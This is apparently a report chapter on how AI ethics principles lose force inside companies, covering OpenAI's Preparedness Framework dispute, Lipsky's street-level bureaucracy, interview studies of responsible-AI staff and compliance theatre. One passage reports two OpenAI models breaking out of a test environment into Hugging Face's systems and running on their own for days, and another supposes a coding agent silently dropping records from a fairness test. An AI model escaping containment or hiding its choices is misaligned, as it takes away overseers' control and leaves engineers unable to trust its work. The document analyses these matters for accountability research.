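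The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read the safeguards column literally. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore a California law, SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said that proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that its internal experts agreed.

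The text supports the Midas Project's reading, though less decisively than Calvin suggested. The autonomy condition appears in the explanation of the risk but not in the list of requirements. In another table, OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a potential response whenever a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models. However, under the framework, OpenAI's staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could come about, which is some reason to read the explanation and the requirements together.

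The wording also seems to have confused people who had no interest in defending OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability but added "probably", and described the rules on autonomy as confusing. Months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

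In practice, the two readings differ mainly over the burden of proof. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have relied on the model's limited autonomy, but it would have had to argue the point in a safeguards report. On OpenAI's reading, it owed no such report unless the model was autonomous.

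That was hard to establish either way, because OpenAI admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had to use proxies. The model solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attack scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security company Irregular tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

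Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that a developer who cannot rule out a dangerous capability should assume the model has it. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity but assumed the opposite for autonomy. This objection seems right however one reads the table.

The framework's wording came up again in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, and critics asked whether they had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026),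 the founder of the Midas Project said that a plain reading covered the incident, but acknowledged that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had met the threshold.

### The case for vague principles

Vagueness has good effects as well as bad ones, and *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews both. One good effect is that it permits agreement. The issuers of most of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected could endorse fairness because the word didn't commit them to a metric. If it had required them to choose between equal precision and equal false positive rates, some would probably have left it out. A shared word at least gives employees something to appeal to when a product looks unfair.

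Vague wording also leaves room for judgment where a precise rule would give the wrong result. The hiring company requires women's shortlisting rate to reach 90% of men's, which is workable with 50 qualified women in the trial. With only five, a single rejection lowers their rate from 100% to 80%, so one applicant can decide whether the tool passes.

OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity shows how judgment can produce more caution than a strict rule. Under its framework, decisions about thresholds reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI used that latitude to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity capability without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. A rule requiring proof would have allowed OpenAI to release the model with fewer safeguards.

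The weakness of this defence is that the company makes the judgment itself. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI leaves the decision to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee also advises on safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A judge who applies a vague legal standard such as "reasonable care" should have no stake in the result. In the February dispute, OpenAI wrote the text, decided what it meant and stood to gain from that decision.

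Companies also have a selfish reason to prefer vague promises, because promising less leaves them less to violate. Mowshowitz, who believed OpenAI had violated its framework, observed that penalties would punish the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

In October 2026 OpenAI deliberately removed detail from its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It kept some firm boundaries and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, so the new version is clearer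 about priorities than a plain list of five values would be.

The change makes sense if a capable model that understands the reasons for a rule copes better with situations nobody foresaw when writing it. It does make compliance harder to check. Anyone can see whether a model has broken a formatting rule, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer showed care. Researchers could measure the disagreement by asking several readers whether the model followed the Model Spec in the same set of difficult conversations and counting the split verdicts. If the readers often disagree, the behaviour rewarded in training will depend on who grades it.

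## How much do engineers decide for themselves?

Engineers with deadlines often decide how to interpret a vague principle. Frontline public employees, whom Lipsky studied, had long been in a similar position.

### Lipsky's theory of frontline work

In *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky uses the term "street-level bureaucrat" for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what they receive. Discretion is the room to choose among courses of action that the rules permit or do not settle. Officials need it because no rule can settle every case in advance. For example, an official may have to decide whether a benefit claimant is employable, or whether a student's parents are really unwilling to pay their share (Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002).

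Lipsky attributes a policy's drift from its text to frontline workers' working conditions, not to their discretion alone. They have more cases than they can handle properly, and extra staff may not help for long because a better service attracts more people. Their goals also conflict. For example, a welfare official should be generous to people in need and careful with public money, often in the same short interview. Their performance is also hard to measure. A supervisor can count the files an official closed this week but can't easily tell whether the decisions in them were good, so the official learns to focus on closing files.

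Lipsky saw a "built-in contradiction" in this kind of work. A caseworker is supposed to respond to each person's circumstances but has too many clients to do so, whereas a drill sergeant can get results without knowing recruits individually.

Workers cope by developing routines. They ration their time by making people wait, or by not mentioning a benefit that would take hours to arrange. They sort people into a few familiar types and treat everyone of the same type alike. Where they can, they choose easy cases, a habit known as creaming. A job counsellor whose office counts placements may concentrate on clients who would soon have found work anyway.

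This can change a policy even if nobody opposes it. If a programme is meant for the long-term unemployed but its counsellors spend most of their time on people who lost their jobs last month, it has become a programme for the recently unemployed. This is how workers' routines, in Lipsky's words, "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

### The same pressures in an engineering team

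Engineers also run out of time. *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) quotes an academic who didn't want to spend a week on a problem because "I have only got the afternoon". Engineers' goals can also conflict. At the hiring company, they have to make the tool fair, satisfy customers who complain about unqualified candidates, and finish on schedule. They will know at once if they miss the launch date, but they may never find out that the tool was unfair to someone, because the company seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

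The choice of metric is one of several technical decisions that affect what a product does. The choice of data and the design of the model also influence how a system behaves in use, as InfoQ (2026) reported from an engineering talk. The table pairs five such decisions with rough equivalents in frontline work. A blocking bug is a fault serious enough to hold up a release.

| Engineering decision | Frontline equivalent | What might happen at the hiring company |
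|---|---|---|
| Data | Relying on whatever is already in the file | Engineers use the past applications they have, which include few older people. |
| Metric | Working towards what the office counts | They report precision because their software already calculates it. |
| Threshold | Deciding how strictly to apply an eligibility rule | They set the cut-off score so that recruiters get ten names per vacancy. |
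| Test coverage | Rationing time and choosing easy cases | They test the occupations with the cleanest records. |
| Blocking bug | Deciding which problems to take to a supervisor | They list a gap between men and women as a known issue to fix after launch. |

An engineer can change a promise by deciding how much to test. Suppose the tool handles 20 occupations and a proper fairness test takes half a day for each. Testing them all would take ten working days, but the schedule allows two and a half, so the engineer tests the five occupations with the most past applications, which have good records. In these, the tool shortlists 60% of qualified men and 57% of qualified women. The women's rate is 95% of the men's, above the required 90%.

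In the other 15 occupations, the rate is 60% for men and 48% for women, so the women's rate is 80% of the men's. If the five large occupations account for half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, the overall rate for women is 52.5%, or 87.5% of the men's rate, and the tool should have failed. The engineer accurately reported a pass for the five occupations tested, but the company's promise now covers only those five instead of all 20, although no executive decided to narrow it.

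The engineer could have used the same discretion better by testing five randomly chosen occupations. That sample would have taken the same two and a half days to test and would almost certainly have included some occupations where the tool did badly.

Unlike frontline workers, most engineers never meet the people their decisions affect. A caseworker can see that a rule is about to produce an absurd result, and the person across the desk can argue. A rejected job applicant doesn't know which engineer chose the cut-off score. An engineer's decision can also affect more people, because a badly chosen cut-off score applies to every applicant, whereas a harsh caseworker affects only the people they see.

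### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis studied what happens to discretion when software replaces officials. One of their two cases is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials originally had enormous freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

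Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, students entered the information themselves, and the typing jobs began to disappear too.

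Their other case, traffic fines, was similar. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the number plate and a central agency's computers sent out a fine of a fixed amount, whether or not a sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion had moved to software designers and legal policy staff, who decided how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. Each of those decisions applied to thousands of people. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation.

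The change had benefits. An algorithm for student grants does not judge applicants by whether they came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research finding that decisions were legally much sounder when software supported them fully. In the same research, most of the errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. A company that defends its hiring tool by saying that a recruiter makes the final choice should therefore check how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking.

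Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process routine cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching or policing would change in the same way. Hiring software handles a similarly large number of cases, but its designers have more freedom than those of the Dutch grant system, because Dutch law specified much of what that system had to calculate, while no statute defines what makes an applicant qualified for the hiring company's engineers.

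Engineers who use machine learning also see less clearly what they have decided. In a traditional program, the designer writes the rule that turns someone down, whereas in machine learning, engineers choose the data and the objective, and training produces the rule. They can therefore exclude a group of applicants without writing a line of code that does so. Bovens and Zouridis proposed, among other remedies, letting citizens inspect the decision trees that agencies use. A learned model may have no decision tree, so outsiders would need to know about the data, the metric and the tests instead. Bovens and Zouridis also suggested a hardship clause, which lets people raise circumstances that the software does not cover, and this would be easier to apply to machine learning.

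### Whom do practitioners hold responsible?

Even if engineers are the new street-level bureaucrats, many do not describe themselves that way. Orr and Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities, for an average of 48 minutes. They left "ethics" undefined to learn how practitioners used the idea themselves.

All 21 practitioners considered ethics a critical part of their work, but they spread responsibility for it widely. They said legislators, employers and clients set the terms at the start, and users and the AI system itself affected what happened after release. A public-sector practitioner put legality first and called the ethical question "nice to think about". Another, in the private sector, praised a "highly, highly ethical company" whose motto drove its operations, but couldn't remember what the motto stood for.

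The same people said they had considerable freedom in their technical work. One academic said that someone is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". A private-sector practitioner said that accountability never came up with clients because the clients didn't understand the algorithms well enough to ask. This freedom made some of them uneasy. The practitioner who put legality first also admitted making trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences and expectations".

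In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) offer an explanation for why responsibility spreads this way. They interviewed 27 people with AI expertise, mostly engineers and all but one of them men, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Participants often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their agency, capability or responsibility.

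Widder and Nafus trace this largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Engineers can use a module without knowing how it works inside, and can build one without knowing how others will use it. This saves much effort, but it also makes it natural for engineers to regard whatever happens outside their own module as somebody else's job.

Their participants tended to place responsibility further along the chain. A researcher who developed a general method for optimising models could think of no worrying uses beyond the abuses possible with any machine learning. An engineer working on translation software assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and put the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. But a technical lead much closer to the final use, at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients, was glad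 that programme managers kept engineers away from customers.

The hiring company could easily be part of such a chain. The developer of the underlying model expects the hiring company to test for bias in recruitment. The hiring company expects its customers to check the shortlist, and the customers assume that the hiring company has tested the tool. Each expectation is fairly reasonable, but the result is that nobody tests the tool for bias.

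Lack of time and the work's low status made matters worse. One participant had no hours set aside for responsible AI and said that nobody above them had asked for it. Some teams gave their ethics assessments and model cards to contractors, partly because the forms could take surprisingly long. In Lipsky's terms, these teams were rationing their time by handing off the work that earned the least credit. The contractor may then be describing the limits of a model that other people built.

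The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many could describe safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and attribute it to deadlines, rewards for speed over rigour, and tick-box procedures that show compliance without changing the product. Vlasceanu also said that raising concerns "costs you professionally".

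The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The study also relies on what engineers say about themselves. "I wasn't allowed to" is a more comfortable explanation than "I didn't think it was my job", and an interviewer can't easily tell which is true. Vlasceanu plans a larger survey, but it would have the same difficulty unless someone compared the answers with what the engineers had built.

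The difference affects what a company should do. Vlasceanu argues that training individual engineers harder will not help because they already know what is wrong. That follows if they lack only the power to act. If many of them are more like the participants in Widder and Nafus's study, giving them power would not be enough either, because some would assume that using it was someone else's job. The hiring company would have to tell a particular engineer that the fairness test is their job and give them the time and authority to do it.

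### Control over the method, little control over the launch

Engineers can sound both free and powerless, depending on which decisions they are describing. They largely choose how to build and test a product, while other people choose whether to build it and when to release it. At the hiring company, the engineer could pick the five occupations without asking anyone, but would have needed permission to spend another seven and a half days on the remaining 15.

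Engineers' discretion tends to weaken a principle more easily than it strengthens one. An engineer who chooses a weaker reading of "fair" stays on schedule and needs no approval. A stricter reading usually takes more time, which the engineer has to ask for, and the person who can grant it may be responsible for the launch date. This would push the product towards the weaker reading even if engineers cared about fairness as much as their managers did.

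Some teams have used their control over technical work to protect people outside the company. A computer vision engineer told Widder and Nafus about a client who wanted to track the movements of garment workers. The training videos showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and the engineer worried that the system would report anyone who took a break. Nobody on the team openly refused the work, but they kept giving it low priority until the client went away. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector into a system that identifies people.

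Quiet resistance works only while nobody senior asks about the delay, and it sets no rule for the next client. Open resistance can achieve more if enough people join. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped. Orr and Davis regard this as an anomaly. A commentary from the think tank Brookings suggests that perhaps no single employee at an AI company could stop the release of a model they considered too risky. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the company's leaders control that money.

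Moving up one level, to product managers, does not solve the problem. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% of respondents said that they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsible use of generative AI looked like. Most had done something about it, but what they had done varied a good deal:

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% |
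| Testing for fairness or bias | 30% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25% |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system misbehave) | 14% |
| None of the practices listed | 20% |

A product manager can often take some care over private data without asking anyone. Audits and adversarial tests need specialists, money and time, so they usually need support from more senior staff. Interviewees also described incentives to release products, and one said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". Another trusted that colleagues had already approved whatever reached the market.

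Smith and colleagues found that respondents were more likely to report each of eight practices if their company had committed leaders, responsible AI principles or a policy on generative AI. Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight. So principles may have some influence, at least when managers can cite them in arguments about priorities.

Smith and colleagues write that a policy made adversarial testing about 14 times more likely, but their figure of 14.44 is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If, for illustration, 5% of people without a policy did such testing, their odds would be 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76 for people with a policy, which is a probability of 0.76/1.76, or about 43%. In this example, people with a policy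 would still be almost nine times as likely to do the testing.

The policy may not have caused this, though, because a company with a security team is probably more likely both to write a policy and to run adversarial tests. Respondents also reported their own conduct, and only about half described themselves as product managers. Many of the others worked in product marketing or design. The survey is stronger evidence that the more demanding practices are rare than it is of how much a new policy would achieve.

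### When an AI agent writes the code

AI agents that write software can take over some of the small decisions that engineers used to make. If the hiring company's engineer asks an agent to write the fairness test, the agent has to handle applications that do not state the applicant's sex, perhaps by dropping them. An engineer who sees only that the test passed would not know that the agent had made this choice.

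*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) discusses AI in public agencies, but its argument also applies to engineering. It draws on the idea that officials' differing moral outlooks are useful because colleagues correct one another and sometimes question instructions. Widespread use of the same AI systems could reduce that variety. Two engineers who receive the same vague requirement may write different tests and argue about them, but if both use the same agent, they may get the same test with the same omission.

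Schmitz and Bryson also warn of "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines. They think these result from how organisations design their systems and can therefore be avoided. Their advice includes keeping human accountability clear and ensuring that people who work with AI support can check that the AI is functioning correctly. For the fairness test, a particular engineer would have to answer for the code and have enough time to read it.

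Agents could also ease the time shortage behind many of the routines Lipsky described. If an agent prepared the records and ran the tests in an afternoon, the engineer could cover all 20 occupations and would find that the tool misses the 90% requirement, but would still need someone else's permission to delay the launch.

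## What do the people hired to apply the principles report?

At the hiring company, a member of the responsible AI team might ask to delay the launch until the tool passes its fairness test. Since 2019, researchers have been asking practitioners at real companies how such requests turn out.

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies dating up to August 2025. Researchers used interviews in 106 of them, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves watching people at work, and only two used controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, although another passage of the review puts the figure at 38%.

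### More awareness, little priority

Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers that they had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Fairness testing often depended on one motivated employee or followed a public scandal, and some developers came across biases "by happenstance". From 2023 onwards, practitioners more often described regular procedures. Some companies had created specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineer, and some teams looked for bias in their data while they were still deciding what problem the model should solve. A few practitioners had performance targets that included documentation.

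Most of this evidence compares different people at different times. Once companies create specialised jobs, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, and these people will naturally know more about the subject than the developers interviewed in 2019. One study in the review avoids this problem. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously in that time.

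Responsible AI work was taken more seriously but still got little priority. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, researchers reported that companies often put it behind other AI development, a complaint that appears in both 2019 and 2025. Practitioners described understaffed teams that had to work within product teams' deadlines and budgets, which sometimes left time for only a superficial check for bias. Startups had even less time and money for this work.

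The same problem appeared in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Such a company could truthfully tell customers that it required a fairness test, even if nobody on its staff could run one properly.

Both halves of the review can be true at once. If a company doubles its responsible AI team from five people to ten while its products grow from 20 to 80, it is spending more on the work, but each specialist has eight products to check instead of four.

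### Responsible for ethics, but not for the product

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at well-known companies with large operations in California. They called these people "ethics owners" because, in corporate language, a project's owner is responsible for it across departments. Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a primary reason their jobs existed.

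An ethics owner had to turn outside criticism into something colleagues would do. Metcalf and colleagues argue that this could narrow the criticism, because ethics owners worked within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented people can handle any problem, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. A checklist or a piece of bias-testing software fits these beliefs. At the hiring company, proposing a fairness toolkit would be much easier than asking whether software should rank applicants at all.

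One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". An engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. The table summarises what they described as common, what only some had seen, and what they hoped for.

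| Question | Common practice | Emerging practice | What interviewees hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before problems become public, through regular reviews | Early enough to anticipate risks, with company-wide support |
| How does it measure success? | Revenue, clicks and similar figures | Company-wide measures of responsible AI risk | Measures that include effects on society |
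| Who is responsible? | Often nobody in particular | Several teams, each for part of the work | Everyone who works on products, with a review before release |
| What happens when goals conflict? | Individuals rely on their own values and contacts | Rigid incentives discourage people from dealing with the conflict | Leaders apply the company's stated values |

Rakova and colleagues saw the emerging practice in the last row as a step backwards. These companies had given the work some formal structure but still rewarded people for other things.

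In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed. The volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews, and some risked their promotions. To get attention in meetings, practitioners asked questions such as what would happen if ProPublica found out. That tactic depends on a plausible scandal, so it is little help with harms that journalists are unlikely to notice.

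A few years later, many of the volunteers' successors had official jobs but still lacked authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. They found that product teams mostly supported the work but, as in Oakland, could still fail to do what it required.

Senior managers expected frequent launches, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when teams came to them while the product was still an idea.

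Performance metrics and repeated reorganisations also made work harder for ethics staff. One former intern had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing user engagement. The intern never saw strong enough evidence, and without it the company continued to favour engagement. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation could break up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of authority.

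Ali and colleagues conclude that this leaves individuals to carry the risk. If a company has no regular procedure for stopping a launch, someone has to ask the product team to stop it, and that person may be fairly junior. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also among those most committed to the work.

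The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to estimate how common this is, but product managers who don't know the team exists can't consult it early.

### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often launch a minimum viable product, a basic version that they plan to improve later. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) adapted the phrase to describe how much of a company's ethics remains after negotiation with its product teams. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 engineers, product managers, researchers and others who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half of the interviewees worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell to other businesses.

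The people hired to apply the principles had more control over finding problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't require the product team to change anything, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature that customers like. The product team makes the final decision. One scientist, assigned to an important product three months before its release, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

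Staff who cannot order a change have to persuade the product team to make it. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, they did this mainly by presenting an ethical concern as a legal risk or a product defect. The legal argument was the strongest. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, executives' objections no longer mattered. Presenting a concern as a defect worked because product teams already wanted satisfied users. An interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues had learned to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offer to help make a better product.

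A concern that fits neither argument is unlikely to be addressed. One product manager said that when there is no near-term legal risk and fairness would noticeably hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Staff also learned to anticipate the answer and narrowed their requests before making them. The table applies this reasoning to some problems the hiring company might have.

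| Problem with the hiring tool | Legal argument | Product-quality argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shortlists qualified women less often than qualified men. | Strong, because of discrimination law | Moderate, because customers miss good candidates | The team works on it. |
| It misreads applications with an unusual layout. | Weak | Strong, because recruiters notice and complain | The team works on it. |
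| It performs badly in a few rare occupations. | Weak | Weak, because few customers hire for them | The team postpones it. |
| Rejected applicants cannot find out why. | None, where no law requires an explanation | Weak, because applicants are not the customers | Nobody takes it up. |

The real cases were similar. One participant worked on transparency and explainability until the team moved to legal compliance, and felt that it now served the company instead of the people who would use its products. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets.

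Even when a concern reaches a product team, the team may reinterpret it. If the team regards offensive output as a risk to the company, the quickest solution may be to block any output that mentions certain identities. That lowers the company's risk, but one participant warned that it could also erase the groups concerned. Another said that a company introduced a blocklist before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the blocklist broke other systems.

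During crises such as elections, public unrest or a scandal, companies temporarily gave ethics staff much more say over products, and some emergency measures lasted. One engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content in such periods grew into a broader project. This added influence helps with problems that have already become public, but several participants said their companies had known about some widely reported faults in generative AI products before release and had not prioritized fixing them.

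The theory predicts that principles backed by law will do better than those that are not. The review by Deng and colleagues offers some support. It includes four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. Privacy, the area where practitioners had the most experience of regulation, came first in all four, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. However, practitioners may simply care more about privacy, and a ranking of concerns does not show which ones led to changes in products.

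Lack of authority is also a weaker explanation at companies with established release procedures. At some participants' companies, a responsible AI review had become as routine as the privacy and security reviews. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to question possible cherry-picking of data. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these procedures strengthened the ethics staff's position but did not end the conflict over who owned the product.

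Some staff did not want to make the final decision. The scientist with three months before release was frustrated by the compromises but thought that product managers should decide, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. A dropped concern is therefore not always a failure. Even a careful manager might reject a fix that would prevent a minor harm to a few people but make the product much worse for everyone else. Interviews can show that companies drop concerns that lack a legal or commercial argument, but they give little idea of how often the companies should have acted on those concerns.

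### From ethics jobs to compliance jobs

If legal arguments work best, companies might be expected to hire more people who can make them, and Donig reports roughly that in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*. Donig, a research fellow at All Tech Is Human, has tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible tech workforce. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicists, algorithmic auditors and diversity specialists, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. By then, technical roles focused on compliance and regulation made up 66%.

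Donig concludes that the field has "largely evaporated", but a falling share does not show how many jobs were lost. Suppose there were 1,000 jobs in 2021, 580 of them focused on ethics. If the total stayed at 1,000, only 80 ethics jobs would remain in 2025, a fall of 86%. If the total tripled, 240 would remain, a fall of 59%. The number of ethics jobs would have held steady only if the total had grown to 7,250. Growth that fast seems unlikely, so the number probably did fall, but Donig's article gives no totals, sample or method, so the size of the fall can't be calculated from it.

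How jobs are categorized also matters, because an auditor who tests hiring software for discrimination could count as an ethics worker in 2021 and a compliance worker in 2025 while doing much the same job. The change is more serious if the new job covers only the tests that a law requires. Donig argues that the work has shifted in this way, from asking what kind of AI systems to build to carrying out requirements that someone else has set. She adds that companies increasingly fill the remaining ethics roles with temporary contractors who have no power over the product.

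This is consistent with the growth in specialised roles that Deng and colleagues found, because a company can employ more people with "responsible AI" in their titles while giving fewer of them permission to question a product's purpose. The hiring company, for example, could improve its testing for sex discrimination but have nobody allowed to ask why rejected applicants get no explanation.

The jobs have also been insecure. Several people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues lost theirs before or after the interviews, and one said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". At one company, a senior ethics employee lost a full-time job while a colleague took on some of the work as a volunteer. Rakova and colleagues had found volunteer work of this kind to be common in 2019, so a company that has moved towards professional staff can move back.

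### What interviews cannot show

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain their 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may understate the problems if the people with the worst experiences were the most afraid to talk, or overstate them if contented employees saw no reason to spend an hour with a researcher.

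Researchers also often find participants by asking earlier ones for introductions, as they did in three of the studies above. Different teams may therefore have interviewed people from the same circles, or the same people. The more than 120 studies that report the complaint about low priority are not all independent evidence for it.

Most of the interviewees also describe only one side of a dispute. Ethics staff may say that a product team ignored them, while the product manager might say that their request was vague and arrived two days before launch. Ali and colleagues did speak to four people in machine learning whose work did not focus on responsible AI. One, a director at a large company, had never felt a need to consult its fairness team and said that ethical issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, which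 gives readers reason to doubt the director's account. Such a check is usually impossible because researchers have to conceal company names to protect the people they interview.

Interviewees in the United States may also be a poor guide to practice elsewhere, because companies may neglect different principles if their staff see different risks. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia. One of the nine compared technology workers in China and the United States. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequalities, while the Chinese participants were more optimistic and saw it as a way to reduce income gaps between regions.

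The review contains little evidence about the companies that make the most capable models. Most of the studies it covers concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that score or classify people, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether a specialist at one of these companies has more influence, because safety is more prominent there, or less, because the pressure to release is greater.

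Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which might incline them to describe companies' practices kindly. All nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing, which might incline them to think well of interview research. Their finding that companies neglect the work is unflattering to employers like Microsoft, so the affiliation is more of a reason for caution about the progress they report than about the neglect.

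Hardly anyone measured the products, which is the largest gap. An interviewee can describe a review meeting in detail without knowing whether it changed the software. Many participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues admitted that they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. They often couldn't say what the company did with their measurements and recommendations.

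Company records could answer some of these questions. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves a product update that exceeds a limit on bias. At the hiring company, that would mean counting the vice-president's exceptions.

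## When does compliance produce paperwork and leave the product unchanged?

Compliance theatre is activity that shows adherence to a rule without changing what a company builds or releases. The Manchester researchers used the term for the tick-box procedures that engineers described to them. If the hiring company counted its vice-president's exceptions and found none, the tool might have met the fairness requirement every time, or the company might have been running a review that no product could fail.

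Sociologists have studied this problem since the 1970s. They call it decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, or between that practice and the result it is meant to produce.

### Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow

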